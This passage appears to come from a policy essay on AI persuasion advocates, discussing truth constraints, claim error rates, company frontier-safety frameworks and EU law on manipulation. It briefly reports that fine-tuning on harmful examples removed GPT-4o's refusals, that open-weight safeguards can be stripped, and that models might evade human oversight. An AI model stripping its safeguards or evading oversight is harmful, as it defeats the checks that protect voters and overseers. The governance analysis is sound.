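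A truth constraint is also hard to apply to disputed facts. Suppose three hypothetical studies estimate that outside testing catches 10, 25 and 60 percent of the serious faults that developers miss. An advocate that cites only the last study makes an accurate claim but leaves a misleading impression. It could give all three figures and explain why they differ, but then someone has to decide which studies to include. If the bill's opponents have a veto, they can call everything disputed. As a compromise, experts from both sides could write down what they agree on, and the advocate could label everything else as disputed and say who disputes it. This would be fairer but less engaging, and the advocate would lose some listeners.

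A long series of claims can overwhelm someone's judgment even if every claim is accurate. Even with a truth constraint, a few claims will be wrong. If 2 percent are, and errors are independent, a conversation with 37 claims contains at least one error with probability $1-0.98^{37}$, or about 53 percent. With 12 claims, the probability is 22 percent. The developers could limit the advocate to two or three claims per message, each with a source. The British experiments suggest this would reduce its persuasive effect by about 4 points, the amount the AI's effect fell when it had to write at human length and speed. The reduction may be smaller when the advocate answers an objection the listener has already stated, since short replies worked at least as well as long ones on conspiracy believers.

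### Who can remove the rules

A truth constraint may be only a few sentences in the advocate's instructions, so a losing campaign can delete them the week before the vote. Training the model to be accurate makes the constraint only slightly harder to remove if the campaign can retrain the model. In the FAR.AI test, GPT-4o refused to argue for 10 to 40 percent of clearly harmful topics, but it almost never refused after Kowal and colleagues trained it on harmful examples. The campaign could instead have an independent group run the advocate, publish its instructions and let opponents test it at any time. The campaign could still switch to another system, but people could see the switch.

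A company that hosts the model can add rules that its customers can't edit. Anthropic used to forbid all lobbying and campaign content. After users complained that this blocked policy research and civic education, it narrowed the ban to political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. None of this helps if the campaign runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that people with a model's parameters may be able to remove its safeguards.

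Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks they assess before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it out of that process and left it to the Model Spec, limits on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't say which of these conditions persuasion fails. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage rules. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again.

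Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would have to argue in writing that its safeguards are adequate. Its reviewers may consider whether rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. The threshold covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others. Google DeepMind deals separately with models that might evade human oversight, although on the strong claim the same ability underlies both dangers. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest revision as an overall improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability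 to outsiders.

European law also judges manipulation mainly by its results. As Akbulut and colleagues summarize, Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. An advocate that frightens the parent into signing a petition has manipulated her, but a court might not consider a signature and a bad night significant harm. The engineer who never hears about the clause on open-weight models would also have difficulty showing significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measure less serious harms as well, partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.
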